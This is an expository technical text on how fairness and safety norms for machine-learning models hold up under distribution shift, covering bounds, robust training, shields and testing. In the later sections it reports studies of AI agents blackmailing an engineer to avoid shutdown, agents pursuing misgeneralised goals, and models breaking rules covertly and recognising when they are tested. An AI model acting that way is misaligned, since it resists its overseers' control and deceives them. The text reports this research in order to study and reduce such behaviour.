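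The odds that a flagged patient is ill equal the group's odds of illness multiplied by TPR/FPR. Predictive values therefore stay equal only if the odds of illness change by the same factor in both groups. Asiaee and Aryan's theorem on predictive values singles out the case where TPR/FPR is the same in both groups, but an equal ratio does not by itself keep predictive values equal. In the example, the ratio is 8 in both groups, and the predictive values still become unequal.

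### A fault in the model or in the norm?

The 14-point gap arose because illness became more common in one group. The model has not changed, and it finds ill patients in both groups as reliably as before. If a flag leads to useful care, the hospital should want more flags in the group with more illness. Forcing that group's acceptance rate back to 24% would do harm. With 40% of the group ill, even a perfect model would then miss two in five ill patients, whereas the present model misses one in five. If the hospital's purpose was to give ill patients in both groups the same chance of care, equal acceptance rates served that purpose only while the groups were equally ill, and the hospital should now replace the norm.

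The answer may differ if being flagged is a burden or the recorded outcomes are unreliable. Suppose a model flags people for police attention, and "prevalence" means the share of a group with a recorded arrest. Arrests in one group could double because police patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily. Error rates measured against those records could stay equal across groups, and the gap in acceptance rates might be the only sign of a problem. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that norms based on error rates rely on unbiased outcome labels. They also describe equal acceptance rates as controversial where prevalence differs between groups, so neither norm is a safe default.

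The hospital has to choose because it cannot keep all three norms. If error rates are equal but prevalence differs between groups, acceptance rates must differ unless the model is no better than chance, and predictive values must differ unless the model raises no false alarms or never flags an ill patient. In another of Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, setting a separate threshold for each group cut the gap in acceptance rates from 10.6 points to 2.0 but increased the sum of the gaps in TPR and FPR from 2.9 points to about 15. Asiaee and Aryan describe the choice of criterion as a normative decision that their results do not settle, and they warn against using a change in prevalence to dismiss fairness complaints that have other causes.

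### When the inputs or the right answers change

Equal error rates can fail under a covariate shift. Suppose a model detects 90% of ill patients under sixty and 60% of older ones, with an FPR of 10% and a prevalence of 20% at every age. If two thirds of the patients in each of two groups are under sixty, both groups have a TPR of ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60%, or 80%. If one group ages until only a third of it is under sixty, its TPR drops to 70%. The groups' TPRs now differ by ten points, but their acceptance rates differ by only two, 24% against 22%. After the prevalence shift, the acceptance rates differed more than the error rates.

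Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, give a condition for each norm to carry over. For equal error rates, the data the model uses must keep the same distribution among the ill members of each group and among the healthy ones. For equal acceptance rates, the distribution need only stay the same in each group as a whole. The hospital can check the second condition as soon as new patients arrive, but it can't check the first until it knows which of them are ill. Singh and colleagues say that such assumptions must rest on background knowledge of plausible shifts.

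A pure concept shift, by contrast, changes only the right answers and leaves the distribution of the patients' data the same, so the model goes on flagging the same share of each group. Equal acceptance rates therefore survive any such shift, however inaccurate the model becomes. This is a weak reason to choose the norm because, as Barrainkua and colleagues point out, a model can satisfy it by accepting members of a disadvantaged group at random.

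### A limit on the damage from any shift

The algebra so far needs an assumption about what stays the same. A cruder calculation works for every shift. With v(x, y) equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, as in a training constraint, the violation rate changes by

Σ [ Q(x, y) − P(x, y) ] · v(x, y)

The sum is as large as it can be when the model violates the norm on every case that became more common and on none that became rarer. The violation rate can therefore rise by at most

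TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ | Q(x, y) − P(x, y) |

This is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. It compares combinations of inputs and right answers, so it also covers concept shift. The bound also applies when v is a degree of violation between 0 and 1.

In the rare-case example, where rare requests grew from 0.5% to 10% of an assistant's conversations, the distance is 9.5 points. The violation rate started at 0.4%, so the bound is 9.9%, while the true rate was 4.2%. The bound is too high because it counts every additional rare case as a violation, but the assistant violated the norm in only 40% of them.

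If the company knows the violation rate for each kind of case, it can calculate the change exactly. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, does this for a world that alternates between calm and crisis:

change in risk = (change in the share of crisis cases) × (risk in a crisis − risk in calm)

With rare conversations in place of crises, this gives 9.5 points × (40% − 0.2%), or 3.8 points, the true increase. The company can measure the second factor before release by testing the assistant on rare cases. The first factor depends on what users do after release.

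The total variation bound also gives a safety margin. An assistant with a violation rate of 0.4% and a limit of 1% will stay within the limit under any shift of up to 0.6 percentage points. That margin is small, and in the example the norm held until the shift reached about 1.5 points. But the guarantee holds no matter which cases become more common.

### Bounds on fairness gaps

A hospital that can say roughly how far prevalence might move can get a tighter limit. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, look for the worst gap between groups under any Q within stated bounds. For acceptance rates in two groups under a prevalence shift, they prove that

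new gap ≤ old gap + B₁ · |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ · |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

where B is the largest change in prevalence that the group might undergo. In the example prevalence moves by 0.2 in one group and stays put in the other, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, which is exactly the true gap. If the hospital knew only that prevalence might move by up to 0.2 in either group, the bound would be 28 points. A gap that wide would need prevalence to rise in one group and fall to zero in the other. If prevalence rose by the same amount in both, there would be no gap at all, but the bound takes no account of direction.

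For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues add a term for each group:

√( β(1 − β) · Var(w) )

Here β is the old acceptance rate and w is the ratio of each input's new frequency to its old one, with the variance taken over the old inputs. In the ageing example, patients under sixty became half as common and older ones twice as common, so Var(w) is 0.5. With β at 24%, the bound allows the acceptance rate to change by up to 30 percentage points, but it actually changed by two. The bound is this loose because it must also hold for models whose flags depend entirely on age, and this model's flags hardly depend on age.

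Chen and colleagues checked both bounds against about 1.6 million records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, covering all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. Their models used ten facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The two groups were women and men. In one experiment, they trained models on a state's 2014 data and applied them to the same state in 2018. A statistical test suggested that changes over time were mostly prevalence shift, so they used the first bound. It overestimated the real growth in the acceptance gap but gave the right order of magnitude. In the other experiment, they moved models between states, where the differences looked more like covariate shift, and the second bound was useful only for some thresholds.

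These results are encouraging if the bounds are used as a quick warning, but less so for a lender with a limit of three points, because a bound of the right order of magnitude can still be several times too high. The bounds were also not strict guarantees in the census data, because neither assumption held exactly there. A lender facing both kinds of shift cannot simply add the two bounds. As Chen and colleagues explain, that would require knowing the distribution after the first shift and before the second.

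Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, instead calculate the highest average loss a model could have under any Q that lies within a chosen distance of P and has equal prevalence in every group. They use the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. The bound is tight when only the proportions of groups and outcomes change, and looser when anything may change. As with Chen and colleagues' B, someone has to choose the distance.

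### Estimating a bound from inputs alone

Measuring the distance between P and Q would be better than guessing it, but Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of conversations from the same week share almost none, so a naive comparison would put the distance near 100%.

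Their solution is to count only the differences that matter to the kind of model in use. For a class of models that give yes-or-no answers, they prove that

error under Q ≤ error under P + d + λ

Any two models in the class disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q. The term d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error under P and error under Q that any single model in the class can achieve.

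To prove the bound, let g be the model that achieves λ, and let f be the model in use. Under Q, f can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most d more often under Q than under P, and under P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So f's error under Q is at most the sum of f's error under P, g's errors under P and Q, and d.

A hospital can estimate d without knowing who is ill. It trains a classifier to tell last year's patients from this year's and tests it on equal numbers of each. If a classifier of the right kind can do no better than 50%, d is about zero, while an accuracy of 60% puts d at about 20 points. Measuring λ, however, requires correct labels from Q. If the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped overnight, much as in the textbook's example, d would be zero but λ would be 100%, making the bound useless.

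Sampling error makes the bound looser still. With m unlabelled cases from each distribution, it gains the term

4 · √( (2V · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

where V measures how flexible the class of models is and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. For a very simple class with V = 10, with 10,000 cases from each distribution and δ at 5%, this term alone is about 57 points. Getting it down to 5 points would take about two million cases from each, and V is far larger for neural networks.

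Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, asked whether any bound of this family would work in practice. Of the 25 they listed from the literature, 22 contained a term that no one could estimate without right answers from Q, even under favourable assumptions, and none of the original papers had calculated the value of its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then calculated four bounds for networks that classified handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They set up both tasks so that covariate shift held and P included every kind of case in Q. All four bounds exceeded 100%, so they guaranteed nothing.

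Using part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation made some of the bounds informative. The best bound that needed no labels from Q reweighted the training examples to match the new inputs. But it assumed covariate shift, which Breitholtz and Johansson say no statistical test can verify.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a method that Rosenfeld and Garg published in 2023 to get round these problems. It trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the model in use on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The extra disagreement estimates how much the error could grow. The method avoids a search over all pairs of models, but its guarantee holds only if the critic finds at least as much extra disagreement as the right answers would show, and the hospital does not have those answers.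 *ODD* (2025) proposes another way to estimate performance from unlabelled cases, and notes that the older bounds seldom give a direct estimate because their distances are hard to measure.

Another complaint, made in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), is that existing theories oversimplify by giving each input a single fixed label. Of two loan applicants with identical files, one may repay and the other default, and a recession may change only the probability of default. The objection does not apply fully to Ben-David and colleagues, who allow fractional labels, but it matters for any lender who wants to measure a concept shift.

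### The term that a certificate cannot omit

Tighter mathematics will not remove all of this uncertainty. Poudel considers a certificate, meaning an upper limit on future risk that someone calculates from training data and that must hold whatever share of crisis cases the future brings. Poudel's result is that any valid certificate must exceed the measured risk, plus an allowance for sampling error, by at least

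(|p − π̂| − η) · d

Here p is the future share of crisis cases, π̂ is their share in the training data, η is the possible error in π̂, and d measures how different the two conditions look to the class of models. The mismatch term is needed because a promise about every future in a range has to cover the worst of them. If rare cases may grow to 10% of conversations, a company that certifies a violation rate of 1% for its assistant is wrong, because the rate is 4.2% in one of those futures. The mismatch term comes from the promise, so the actual risk does not rise if the future turns out to resemble the training data.

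Poudel also tested whether a developer could estimate the mismatch term in advance, using daily prices for ten stock-market indices from 2000 to 2025. Poudel trained five types of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise the next day, then tested them on the following two years. When the term was calculated from the actual share of crisis days in those two years, its correlation with the change in error was 0.73. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Poudel calculated the change in error from the same share. When the term was estimated from the training years alone, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. A classifier could tell crisis days from calm ones with about 96% accuracy, but eight years of prices gave almost no indication of how many crisis days the next two would contain.

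Hospital admissions may be easier to forecast than stock markets because influenza arrives every winter. But a hospital that wants a guarantee has to state the range of future conditions the guarantee covers, and choosing that range is partly a judgement.

### Norms against kinds of shift

The table below shows whether a model that met a norm under P will still meet it under Q. Each column changes only one thing, although Barrainkua and colleagues observe that most real shifts combine several changes. "Holds" means only that the model still meets the norm, which may by then be outdated.

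| Norm | Group sizes change | Prevalence changes within groups | Mix of inputs changes | Right answers change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the overall error rate | Holds if each group is within the limit | Holds if the error rates for ill and healthy patients are both within the limit | Holds if every kind of input is within the limit | Can fail |
| Equal error rates | Holds | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
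| Equal acceptance rates | Holds | Fails unless the changes balance | Can fail | Holds, however wrong the answers |
| Equal predictive values | Holds | Fails unless the odds change by the same factor | Can fail | Can fail |
| Accurate risk estimates | Holds if accurate within each group | Fails | Holds if accurate for every input | Fails |
| No violation on any case that P can produce | Holds | Holds | Holds unless new kinds of case appear | Can fail |

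## Training a model to keep a norm when conditions change

If a likely change would cause a model to violate a norm, the developer can alter the training problem in advance. This makes sense only for norms that should still apply after the change. In the hospital example, training a model to keep acceptance rates equal after one group became sicker would have done harm. But a limit on leaked addresses or dangerous insulin doses serves the same purpose whoever the users or patients are. Developers have several ways to make a model's compliance depend less on P.

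### Training for the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces P with a set U of distributions and trains for the worst of them:

minimise over f: the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

A norm can require the violation rate E_Q[ v(f(x), y) ] to stay within the limit c for every distribution Q in a set U. Anderson and colleagues explain that if the real deployment distribution lies in U, the worst-case loss over U is an upper bound on the loss in use.

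The difficulty lies in choosing U. Suppose the company in the rare-case example expects rare cases to make up between 0.5% and 10% of conversations. The violation rate rises in a straight line with their share, so the worst mix is the one with 10%. If the assistant still violates the norm in 0.2% of routine cases, a 1% limit requires

0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × (violation rate in rare cases) ≤ 1%

The violation rate in rare cases therefore has to fall from 40% to about 8%. To train for this mix, the company can give each rare conversation 20 times its usual weight and each routine one slightly less than usual. This raises the multiplier λ, as retraining on the new mix would, but adds no new information. A sample of 10,000 conversations contains about 50 rare ones, so a measured violation rate of 8% among them has a standard error of almost four percentage points. The company would need to collect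 or write many more rare conversations.

Often nobody can say which cases will become more common. Developers then usually let U contain every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, use three measures of distance to train language models for users whose preferences differ from the raters'. One is the chi-squared divergence:

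Σ P(x, y) · ( Q(x, y)/P(x, y) − 1 )²

This measure and the similar Kullback–Leibler divergence compare how common each case is under Q and under P. A set defined by either can include distributions in which observed cases are more common, but not distributions containing cases that never occur under P. The third measure, the Wasserstein distance, is based on how far cases must move to turn P into Q, so its set can include distributions with new cases that resemble old ones. The developer must also decide what counts as resemblance. A request in Welsh for someone's address is close to the same request in English if distance is based on meaning, but far from it if distance is based on spelling.

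Defining U by distance means the company doesn't have to name the change, but it makes the norm much harder to meet. The table shows how low the assistant's overall violation rate would have to be today for the 1% limit to hold throughout each set. Every set after the first includes the growth of rare cases to 10%.

| Changes that the 1% limit must survive | Highest violation rate allowed today |
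|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Rare cases grow to at most 10%, and routine violations stay at 0.2% | 0.24% |
| No conversation becomes more than 20 times as common | 0.05% |
| Any Q at least as close to P, by chi-squared divergence, as the mix with 10% rare cases | 0.0055% |

The limit in the last row is about one violation in 18,000 conversations. It is this strict because the chi-squared set includes distributions in which a very rare failure is more than 180 times as common. Knowing which requests might become more common is therefore very useful to the company.

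Sahu and Wells tested their methods on three alignment tasks, including mixtures of preferences that were absent from training. The methods did better than both ordinary training and earlier robust methods. The tests cover changes in what users prefer, but not a rise in harmful requests, the change that matters most for a limit on violations.

### Limits on single cases and on the worst tail

A developer can also stop averaging and set a limit for each case. In Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, the requirement is

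ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ ε for every case that P can produce

Training then uses a separate multiplier for each example. Among the 10,000 conversations above, the assistant would violate the norm in about 20 of the 50 rare ones. An average limit gives all of them the same near-zero multiplier. With individual limits, each of the 20 has its own multiplier, which keeps rising until the assistant meets the norm in that conversation. If the assistant met the norm in every conversation, it would still do so after any change in how often each one occurs.

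Some limits may be impossible to meet, perhaps because an example is mislabelled or unusually hard. The method can therefore relax the limit on the i-th example to ε + uᵢ and add a penalty of β times the average of uᵢ², so a large β allows little slack.

Hounie and colleagues tried this on small language models with three tasks: refusing harmful requests, deciding when to call a software tool, and ranking search results. They measured the average loss on the worst 5% of test cases. Replacing an average limit with individual limits reduced this loss from 0.31 to 0.09 for refusals, from 18 to 9.4 for tool calls, and from 120 to 2.4 for ranking. Tightening the average limit did not have this effect, because the model met it by improving further on easy cases while the worst violations remained.

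The model with individual limits refused every harmful test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for other methods that reached the same refusal rate. The paper also reports a better average result on the main objective in all three tasks, but its figures for tool calling don't support this. The loss there was 7.5 with individual limits and 7 with an average limit, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the test cases came from the same datasets as the training examples, and the researchers did not prove how closely the model would keep to the limits on new cases, even under P. The results are good evidence of a smaller tail but only indirect evidence that a norm would hold under a distribution shift.

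A limit on the worst tail is a compromise between a limit on the average and a limit on every case. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In robust optimisation, if no case may become more than 20 times as common, the most harmful Q consists entirely of the worst 5% of cases. The average cost under that Q is the CVaR, so a tail limit gives the same protection as the third row of the table.

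CVaR belongs to a family called spectral risk measures. If C(q) is the cost at quantile q, so that C(0.9) exceeds the cost of 90% of responses, a spectral risk measure is

∫ w(q) · C(q) dq

where the weight w never falls as q rises. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the top 5% gives CVaR. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, used such weights in RAD, the successor to Safe RLHF. RAD compares the new model's costs with the original model's at each quantile and requires the weighted improvements to add up to a set amount. Quantiles that get worse are not subtracted, so large gains on mild cases could hide a loss on severe ones. The guarantee about spectral risk is complete only if no quantile gets worse.

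The team trained a language model with three billion parameters under seven weightings, three times each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF. On prompts like those in training, the cost model rated 93% of the Safe RLHF model's answers as harmless. The figure was 97% with CVaR weights, 92% with equal weights, and 88% with nearly all the weight on a single quantile. The same cost model guided training, so its ratings may overstate how harmless the answers are for every method.

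HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, was a better test of changed conditions. Another language model judged which of two answers was less harmful. A weighting that rises exponentially towards the worst costs beat Safe RLHF in 28% of comparisons, lost in 20% and tied in the rest. Equal weights won 38% and lost 40%. The CVaR model won 29% and lost 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Emphasizing the tail thus seems to help somewhat with unfamiliar prompts, while constraining the whole distribution without that emphasis does not. However, three of the seven weightings, including CVaR, produced less helpful answers than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model.

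### Unseen patients and a filter on actions

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests whether constraints still hold when the patient population changes in simulated diabetes care. It compares eight algorithms that learn to recommend insulin doses and meals while keeping an average safety cost within a limit. The clinical targets are to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time, and to keep a risk index, which penalises low glucose most heavily, below 5.

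For each of three kinds of diabetes care and three age groups, every algorithm trained on a single simulated patient. The researchers then tested the trained algorithms on patients with different insulin sensitivity and absorption, for seven days at a time instead of one. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients. The eighth, PCPO, kept those patients' glucose in range only 37% of the time. On the unseen patients, the other seven all missed both targets, and their time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%.

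A single patient is a very narrow training distribution, so the drop would probably be smaller for a system trained on thousands of people. The choice of algorithm mattered little, since all seven lost between 8 and 13 points even though they enforce the limit in different ways during training.

Kwon and colleagues then left the trained programs unchanged and added a filter, called a shield, to the programs' recommendations. A separate model uses a patient's recent history to forecast how glucose would respond to each of the most likely recommendations. The shield makes a recommendation less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, which is ten above the clinical limit, or rises too high. If glucose has already dropped below 60, the shield blocks insulin and requires carbohydrates.

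The gains were largest in type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, where the two best algorithms improved by about 14 points, to 93% and 95% of time in range. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, and glucose became more variable under three of the algorithms. Across the 24 combinations of algorithm and kind of care, average results met both targets in 2 without the shield and in 14 with it. PCPO still failed for all three kinds of care, because the shield adjusts the program's own preferences and cannot do much if these are poor. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made control worse, because large corrective doses led to low glucose, then extra meals, then high glucose again.

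The shield's guarantee depends on its forecasts. If there is at most a 5% chance that the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, an approved action keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with at least 95% probability. The forecasting model therefore has to stay accurate when patients change. Unlike the original program, it adjusts to each patient's data, but Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could still make its forecasts inaccurate. They have not yet tested the shield on real patients.

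### Relations that hold across environments

Training on one patient gives an algorithm no way to learn which relations differ between patients. With data from several patients or hospitals, a developer can look for relations that hold in all of them, an approach known as invariant prediction. Its best-known form is invariant risk minimisation, proposed in 2019. As *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes it, the method looks for a representation of the input for which a single classifier is the best possible in every training environment at once. If Φ(x) is the representation and e labels the environment, this usually means that

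P_e( y | Φ(x) ) is the same for every e

The hip-fracture model described earlier relied partly on the type of scanner. Suppose that 60% of patients X-rayed on a portable scanner have a fracture at one hospital and 20% do at another, while a visible break in the bone means a fracture 95% of the time at both. No single estimate based on the scanner can be right at both hospitals, so the method should discard the scanner and keep the break. The model's risk estimates would then be accurate at each hospital and in any mixture of the two, as a calibration norm requires.

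The method can only discard relations that vary in the training data. If both hospitals sent their emergencies to the portable scanner, the scanner would look as dependable a predictor as the break. Ignoring which scanner was used also lowers accuracy at any hospital where that information is useful. A relation that has held everywhere can still change, as one did for EuroSCORE when surgical care improved.

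Early comparisons were discouraging. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or outperformed prominent methods designed for new environments on image benchmarks. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits this result with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation. A 2022 comparison on ten datasets found that adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on strong ordinary baselines. These studies justify comparing any robust method with well-tuned ordinary training. But they measured general performance in new environments, and a method that doesn't improve average accuracy may still reduce the worst violations. The more encouraging recent results concern narrower problems, in which the developer can specify what must not happen or create the situations where it might.

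### Learning the intended goal

An agent can also learn a goal that fits the training conditions but fails outside them. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. demonstrated this in trained agents in 2022 and named it goal misgeneralisation. For example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching cheese, which in training is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in deployment, the mouse still runs through the maze skilfully, but it goes to the corner.

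Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved when ordinary training can produce a model that pursues the wrong goal. In their maze example, let a be the share of training mazes in which the intended goal and going to the corner call for different behaviour, and let scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those mazes, so its average score is at most a below the best possible. If training stops within ε of the best average score, and a is no larger than ε, it may produce that mouse.

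Their remedy is to train for the worst regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's own score:

minimise over agents: the maximum over mazes of (best possible score − agent's score)

During training, an adversary searches for mazes with high regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary produces mazes with cheese away from the corner until ignoring it no longer works. An adversary that searched only for low scores could choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach, which would teach the mouse nothing. The team proved that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret also scores within ε of the best under any distribution over the specified mazes.

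In three simulated environments, agents given ordinary training learned the intended goal only when the revealing mazes made up about 10% of training in two environments and 1% in the third. The regret methods usually needed fewer. The strongest version was given the best possible score for each maze, and it was robust even when only one training maze in 100,000 was revealing. Developers seldom know this score, and versions that had to estimate it were less reliable. In an environment with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training. When chests were scarce, the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance, which led to poor estimates of regret.

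An assistant can likewise learn "do whatever the user asks" instead of "help unless it causes harm" if harmful requests are very rare in training. To apply the regret method, the assistant's developer would need a way to generate such requests and a score that remains reliable for them. The theorem covers only the situations in the specified set.

### Teaching the norm and its reason

A developer of language models can also state the norm and explain its purpose, hoping the model will apply it to cases nobody listed. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

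The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to consider ethics and norms, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in these transcripts behaved just as well but gave its reasons more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. Datasets of equal size gave similar results, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from extra data.

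The researchers had even better results with material that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has nothing to gain from misconduct. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of reasoned answers to scenarios like those in the test, and did better on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

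These effects are large, but the explanation is less certain. Answers that give good reasons may also be better in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, on its own models. The researchers add that later models' perfect scores on these scenarios do not rule out harmful actions in others.

Examples of good conduct may not be enough, because safe behavior can be harder to carry over to new tasks than unsafe behavior. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety rules or one that ignored them. In an office task involving customer records, the agents imitated both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, with errors of 16.5 for the safe teacher and 15.8 for the unsafe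 one. On new tasks, the errors rose to 25.9 and 16.9. The gap was wider for a simulated drone flying to new destinations, where the error was 145 for agents imitating a teacher that avoided danger zones and 25 for those imitating one that flew straight through them.

Slutzky and colleagues attribute this to safe behaviour itself. If a drone's destination moves slightly, so does the direct route, but the safe route may have to switch to the other side of a danger zone. They proved a version of this for a simple class of control problems, under conditions that do not always guarantee a gap. The result is less pessimistic for language models than it may seem, because the teacher in the office task had the safety rules in its instructions, while the student saw only the task and the pages on screen. The student had to infer the rules from examples, much like the model that improved only from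 22% to 15%.

Two other projects tried to connect a model's conduct to written principles. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its stated principles agree with its behaviour, and this agreement also improved for categories and principles absent from training. Agreement is weaker than compliance, though, because a model can achieve it by changing the principle it states. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. Covert rule-breaking became much rarer across 26 tests unlike the training data, but the researchers cautioned that models recognising they were being tested may explain part of the drop.

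### The cost of robustness and the limits of foresight

The main objection to robust training is that it reduces performance in ordinary conditions to protect against changes that may never happen, and protects only against changes someone anticipated.

Three of the RAD weightings made answers less helpful, and individual limits reduced the win rate on ordinary instructions. Developers can reduce such losses by accepting less protection. When Hounie and colleagues allowed more slack, the model's drift from its helpful starting point on ordinary instructions fell from 0.2 to 0.09, but the proportion of harmless answers to a set of safety prompts fell from 96% to 60%.

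However, a robust method need not be worse on average. In the refusal and ranking tasks, individual limits gave a better average result on the main objective than an average limit, which wasted effort on cases that already complied. Sahu and Wells also proved, for a much simpler model than a real assistant, that in favourable conditions the error of their robust methods shrinks as fast as that of ordinary training as data accumulate. Even if the ordinary model scores better, a company that needs its norm to hold when rare cases reach 10% should not count giving up that score as a pure loss, since the ordinary model would break the norm.

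The complaint about foresight is harder to answer. A set defined by distance covers changes that nobody has named, but it has the drawback shown in the table, and most such sets still exclude new kinds of case. A shield responds to conditions as they arise, but it works only if its forecasts remain accurate. Teaching reasons is the most promising answer for language models because the improvement extended to scenarios quite unlike the training data. But it offers no guarantee, and the proof that no method can prepare a model for every possible Q applies to it too.

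The company in the rare-case example can combine these methods by requiring a violation rate of at most 8% in the cases it knows about and training the assistant on the reasons for the norm in case users bring requests that nobody foresaw. Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations and principles together seemed to work better than either alone. The company can measure the violation rate directly before release, but to find out whether the assistant has learned the reasons, it needs test situations that differ from everything in training.

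## Testing a norm before release and monitoring it in use

Developers usually check a norm on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it doesn't test the norm under new conditions, because the held-out examples also come from P. To do that, developers need data chosen to differ from the training data.

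### Testing on unseen requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose holding out whole requirements as well as examples. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, extends PAC learning. Each requirement has the three parts of a measurable norm, a loss ℓ, a distribution D and a limit τ, and the requirements are themselves drawn from a population T. The developer trains the model on some of them and tests it on others. The aim is to make this probability small:

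Pr over (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T [ E_D[ ℓ(f, x) ] > τ ]

This is the chance that model f fails a randomly drawn requirement.

The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Rare hazards hardly affect its average loss. In Aligned-PAC, one requirement can cover imitation on ordinary roads and another can limit collisions in hazardous situations, and the developer can give the second as much weight as they choose. A model gets no credit for doing better than a requirement it already meets, so smoother driving on wide roads cannot make up for collisions.

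A tester then has to find out whether success on the training requirements carries over to the rest. Give each requirement a score equal to the square of the amount by which the model exceeds the limit, or zero if the model is within it. The misalignment gap is the average score over the whole population minus the average over the training requirements. The simplest method draws N new requirements from the population and N from the training set, tests the model on k fresh examples of each, and subtracts one average from the other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the result is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

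N = 8 · log(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

with both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 8 × 4.38 / 0.01, or 3,506, and k is 10. The test therefore needs 3,506 new requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10, or 70,120, examples.

The method uses many requirements and few examples of each because requirements differ, and only using more of them averages out the differences. Using few examples of each introduces a smaller error. For instance, if a requirement allows 50% errors and the model makes exactly 50%, its true score is zero. With ten examples, the measured score averages 0.0125, because samples with more than 50% errors raise the score and samples with fewer leave it at zero.

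An error of 0.1 is large enough to hide serious violations. If every requirement had a 1% limit and the model violated each one in 30% of cases, the average score would be only 0.29², or 0.084, so the test could miss the failure. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a better estimator, which tests most requirements on only one or two examples and uses a few thoroughly tested ones to correct the result. Halving the error then takes four times as many examples instead of eight. The number of new requirements still quadruples, and they prove that no method can improve on either rate in the worst case. With the constants in their proof, however, the better estimator needs about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1, and it needs fewer examples than the simple method only below an error of about 0.0015.

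A company that only needs a pass or fail result can use far fewer examples, 2,100 in total. It draws 60 new requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts the model only if its violation rate on those examples is within the limit for all 60. A model whose true violation rate exceeds the limit by more than ten percentage points on over 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. But the test can also reject good models. With a 1% limit, a single violation in 35 examples fails a requirement, so a model that violates each requirement in just 0.1% of cases would pass only about 12% of the time.

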